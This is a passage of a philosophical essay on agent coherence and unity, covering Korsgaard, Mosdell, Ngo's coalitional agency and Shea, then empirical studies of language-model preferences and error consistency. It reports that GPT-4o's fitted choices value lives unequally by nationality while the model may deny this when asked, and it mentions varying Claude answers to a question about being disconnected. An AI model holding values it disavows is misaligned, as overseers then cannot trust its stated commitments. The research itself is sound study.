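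Enoch objects that being unable to leave a game doesn't show that winning it matters. A man who had to play chess forever could still ask whether he had any reason to win. Kolodny doubts, on similar grounds, that we have reasons to be coherent.

The reply also proves less than Korsgaard needs. It shows that anyone who asks for a reason can deliberate, but not that deliberating involves aiming at unity, the aim a shmagent is supposed to lack. A woman who asks why she should be unified cares about at least one reason, but she may be content to leave her other reasons in no particular order. So the fact that we can't leave agency helps Korsgaard only if her third and fourth steps are already sound.

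### Several models of one agent

Korsgaard borrows from Plato the idea that a person resembles a city, whose parts act together under a constitution. Mosdell (2012), in *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents*, warns that every model distorts the thing it represents. Watson and Crick built a model of DNA with cardboard parts, and nobody mistook the cardboard for a feature of DNA. But someone who forgets that Plato's city is a model may conclude that a person contains smaller people.

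Mosdell distinguishes models from theories. Two true theories are also true together, but two accurate models may conflict, because each distorts some of what the other represents correctly. Representing all the features of something as complicated as a rational agent therefore requires several models, as an atlas needs several maps.

This alone doesn't show that agents are disunified. A city may need both a street map and a map of its drains and still be one city. Mosdell's stronger argument concerns how people pursue their ends. On one account, a person should do what an ideally rational version of herself would want. On a second, she should act on the desires that are most deeply her own, and on a third, she should carry out her plans. These accounts sometimes require incompatible actions. Mosdell argues that people can't simply drop any of them, since each is tied to a capacity they can't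 do without, such as making sense of themselves or organising their activities over time.

The woman with the unfinished book might reach three different answers about what to do, depending on the standard she uses. An ideally rational version of her might want her to abandon the book because no publisher will take it. Her deepest desire may be to spend the year with her father, and she has planned to finish the fourth chapter by June. If all three standards are legitimate and nothing ranks them, no single account settles what she should do. But she can still treat the conflict as hers to resolve and give a reason for her decision. Mosdell's argument therefore weakens the case for a single theory of rational agency more than it weakens the case for a standing responsibility for unity.

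Elijah Millgram, who supervised Mosdell's dissertation, had earlier worked with Thagard on choosing the most coherent plan, but his later work suggests that a rational agent may be better off divided. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), Millgram describes human beings as serial hyperspecialisers, who can move into a new niche, learn its standards, and later move to another. A surgeon who becomes a hospital manager and then buys a vineyard needs a different sense each time of what good work is and what is worth worrying about. Habits of judgement that helped her as a surgeon may do harm when she runs the vineyard. So it can make sense for a person's agency to be divided into segments whose priorities she never weighs against each other.

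A person could plausibly have different standards of good work in different parts of her life. This separation is less plausible for money, health and promises, which carry over from one part to another. A surgeon who buys a vineyard still has her mortgage, and an accountant who doesn't apply her professional standards at weekends may lose her savings. A person could therefore have separate values in each part of her life but obligations that apply across all of them, and many people may live this way.

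### An agent as a coalition

Mosdell thinks it a mistake to find smaller people inside a person, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes something close to that. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as smaller agents, each of which understands its situation and looks after its own interests. One of these goals is to make the others more systematic, and it has to bargain with them. Outside pressures strengthen or weaken each goal's position but don't dictate the result.

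The proposal is meant to explain how goals survive changes in an agent's beliefs. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose most important goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who then learns that souls and heaven don't exist. If he kept the goal unchanged, he would have to act on ever more strained guesses about what to do in case God existed after all. It would be more sensible to drop the goal, or to adopt a related one that still makes sense, such as avoiding torture while he is alive.

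An agent that cared only about being systematic might keep simplifying its goals until it had just one simple goal. Ngo thinks an agent's other goals could prevent this, because they would lose influence. Even an unsophisticated goal may keep some influence if it was established early, as people's childhood goals sometimes do.

Ngo calls the idea speculative, and it has difficulties. A broad worldview might understand its situation and defend itself, but a wish for coffee seems unlikely to. It is also unclear what would make a bargain binding, since a later self may be under great pressure to break a promise made by an earlier, more ignorant one. Ngo tentatively answers that a self who breaks such promises can expect later selves to break its own, so every self has something to gain from keeping them. The parts of a mind also share memories and skills, so they are less separate than the American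 states, which Ngo also uses as an example.

### Whether the parts would merge

A common objection to coalitions is that the parts could all do better by merging into a single maximiser. Suppose that one part of the director cares only about patients and another only about staff, and that they have two decisions to make. The units are invented:

| Decision | If the patients' part decides | If the staff's part decides |
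|---|---|---|
| Rota | 30 for patients | 20 for staff |
| Budget | 20 for patients | 30 for staff |

If the staff's part controls the rota and the patients' part controls the budget, each gets 20 units. If they swap responsibilities, each gets 30. The director's choices then fit a single rate, because anyone who valued a unit for staff at between two-thirds and one and a half units for patients would have made the same two choices.

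Suppose each part of an agent maximises expected utility and the parts can agree to lotteries. Call an arrangement efficient if nobody could improve it for one part without making it worse for another. Every efficient arrangement then maximises some weighted sum of the parts' utilities, so an efficient coalition would act like a single maximiser, and bargaining would only determine the weights. The economist John Harsanyi reached a related result in 1955. Wentworth and Lorell's diners had the same incentive to move towards an efficient arrangement, because both gained by giving up their vetoes.

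Ngo doubts that real parts would accept a merger on these terms. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and twice as much cake is twice as good for either of them. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, so a tiny bribe could decide the division. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cake. But an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would want to back out.

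The parts also have reasons to lie, because if their utilities are added up, a part that exaggerates how much it wants something will get more. Ngo therefore expects them to choose procedures that work even if nobody is trustworthy, as when one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a slice. They may also divide up the decisions and accept some waste. Otherwise they would have to hand all their power to a common maximiser and hope that it kept respecting the bargain.

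The objection seems correct for parts that can inspect each other and bind themselves, since they could toss their coin once and then build a maximiser that none of them could back out of. How closely the parts of a human or artificial mind resemble these is an open question. The objection also assumes that each part already has a utility function. *On Goal-Models* gives the example of wanting to create a great cathedral. An architect may know clearly how the whole building should fit together and still find it pointless to ask what chance of one lesser cathedral she would exchange for some chance of another. If the director's parts want things in that way, they have no utilities to add together.

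A coalition can also be unified in the sense used here. If the director's two parts settle on a budget, and she then stands by it, gives reasons for it and revises it when it fails, her commitments form one system, even if they came from a lot of bargaining. They don't form one system if the patients' part decides on some days and the staff's part reverses its decisions on others.

### Shea on unity of purpose

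Nicholas Shea thinks an agent has to avoid undoing its own work in this way. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), he argues that the need for unity is easy to miss because it depends on what one takes a goal to be.

Instrumentalists hold that a system has a goal if the goal makes sense of a pattern in its behaviour. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what something will do by treating it as rational. A chess player does this when she assumes that her computer opponent wants to protect its queen. On this view, a system must be somewhat coherent to have goals at all. If the computer protected its queen on one move and gave it up for nothing on the next, she would have no grounds for saying that it wanted to protect it.

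Realists hold that goals are representations inside a system that take part in computing what it does. This view allows a system to have dozens of goals that undercut each other. Such a system might always calculate perfectly how to achieve whichever goal was active and still achieve none of them.

Shea gives the example of a man at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. If the weights he gives these goals are fairly stable, he takes a moderate plateful. If the weights keep changing, he may pile up his plate, put half of it back in embarrassment, and then return for more. He ends up hungry, and his friends notice his behavior.

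Shea concludes that realists have to add a requirement that instrumentalists get automatically. An agent needs some coherence among its goals, and it needs mechanisms that produce it. Shea treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how sophisticated a system is at pursuing goals and how sophisticated it is at keeping them from interfering with one another. A system with more complex ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour has more ways to undermine itself, so it needs mechanisms that produce coherence more than a simpler system does. Humans are the obvious case, since they have very complex goals and substantial incoherence is normal for them.

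This is a better argument for unity than Korsgaard's, mainly because it requires less of the agent. Shea's agents need not endorse any principle, since a habit or a feature of their design could be enough. But Shea may still require too much by having agents weigh their goals against one another in a stable way. That sounds like having a rate of exchange between goals. The clinic director has no such rate, yet she avoids undermining herself by keeping to her plan once she has bought something. A stable plan and a stable set of weights can both keep an agent from undermining itself, but only the weights give it anything like a utility function.

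The argument implies that an AI program can be very good at achieving goals without being much of an agent. Shea thinks engineers who want to build agents will have to give them ways of achieving unity of purpose, through training or system design, and that existing accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this need.

Whether an agent is unified is a separate question from whether its purposes are its own. A program might pursue an imposed goal with perfect consistency, while a hungry, frightened fox has purposes of its own that conflict. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, which summarises a paper from November of that year, argues that AI agents and living things both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But organisms have purposes of their own, while current AI agents act for purposes that others have imposed on them, even when they pursue goals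 their designers never wanted. Shea doesn't think the difference lies in living tissue as such, so AI systems could come to have their own purposes, and Shea sees tiny hints of this already. Developers could instead keep building more powerful tools.

### What language models prefer

Two research groups have tried to measure coherence in large language models, and their results seem at first to conflict. Both tested models that developers have since replaced.

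For *Utility Engineering*, researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each one. Then they fitted a utility function to the answers, giving every outcome an average utility and some random variation to allow for a model that chooses X over Y only 80 percent of the time.

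The more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. The researchers then offered gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The researchers also asked open questions, including which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

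These tests concern the second and third senses of coherent goals, an ordering without cycles and preferences that maximise expected utility. They are weaker evidence about completeness. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so their answers could not show a preferential gap. Decisiveness was taken as a sign of completeness, but a person can choose decisively between a nurse and a scanner because someone has told her to choose.

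Researchers could look for gaps with the small-improvement test. If a model always chose N over N-minus, but chose each over the scanner half the time, the fitted utility function couldn't reproduce the pattern. A close fit is therefore some evidence against gaps, but only if the list of outcomes contains pairs as similar as N and N-minus.

The study's researchers calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked outright, the same model may deny that it values people from one country above people from another. A person who answered in both ways would rank outcomes in a way that conflicted with a norm she professed. Her preferences could be free of cycles, and her choices could even maximise expected utility, without her commitments as a whole being unified. So unity doesn't follow from coherent preferences, and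 it doesn't guarantee a preference ordering either.

On Shea's distinction, a utility function fitted to choices is evidence of goals in the instrumentalist's sense. The researchers also looked for evidence that would interest a realist, by training simple programs to predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. These predictions improved in larger models. This suggests that the models contain the information, but it is harder to establish whether they use it to decide what to answer.

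### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether AI models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they do something different each time. The research came out of a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They took three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and a family of open models called Qwen3, and gave them science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model did every task. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

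*error = bias² + variance*

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

The programming tasks make the arithmetic easy. Count 1 when a model's code passes a certain test and 0 when it fails, and suppose one model passes in 27 of 30 attempts and another in only 3:

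| Passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

For a single test, the measure is the proportion of attempts that succeed, so a model that nearly always passes counts as far more incoherent than one that nearly always fails.

The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Longer attempts at the same question varied more than shorter ones, though they were about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the rise. Setting a model to reason for longer usually reduced error-incoherence slightly. Averaging several answers reduced it a good deal, since the variance falls in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging is of little use to a system whose actions nobody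 can undo.

Model size had a less regular effect. The larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their reliability in reaching it. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

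Several critics thought this went much too far. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the measure ignores the size of errors, so a system that almost never failed could score as highly incoherent and a rock would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the small networks in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, which is not evidence about whether a capable system would have bad goals. In reply, the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" for the measure.

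*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the questions would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered them. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but holds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

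The programming example shows that the criticism of the measure is correct, and the conclusion about advanced AI depends on that measure. The finding about length is better supported as a correlation. But error-incoherence doesn't correspond to any of the three senses of coherent goals. It compares a model's answers with a target the researchers chose, so it can't identify a goal of the model's that they don't know about. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

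The paper also reports a small survey that does cover goals. Five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The people ranking coherence had to consider both how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function and how far it avoids undermining itself. The clinic director would do badly on the first criterion and well on the second, so her rank would be hard to interpret.

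It is also unclear whether different answers on different runs are a fault in any one agent. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though they picked this example for its unusually high variance. Each attempt started with no memory of the others. If 30 directors with the same training gave different answers about the scanner, nobody would call any of them incoherent. Shea's man at the buffet is incoherent because he undoes his own work within one evening. The closest equivalent for a language model would be undoing its own work within a single long task. In their reply to RobertM, the researchers mention that they did not study consistency within a single run.
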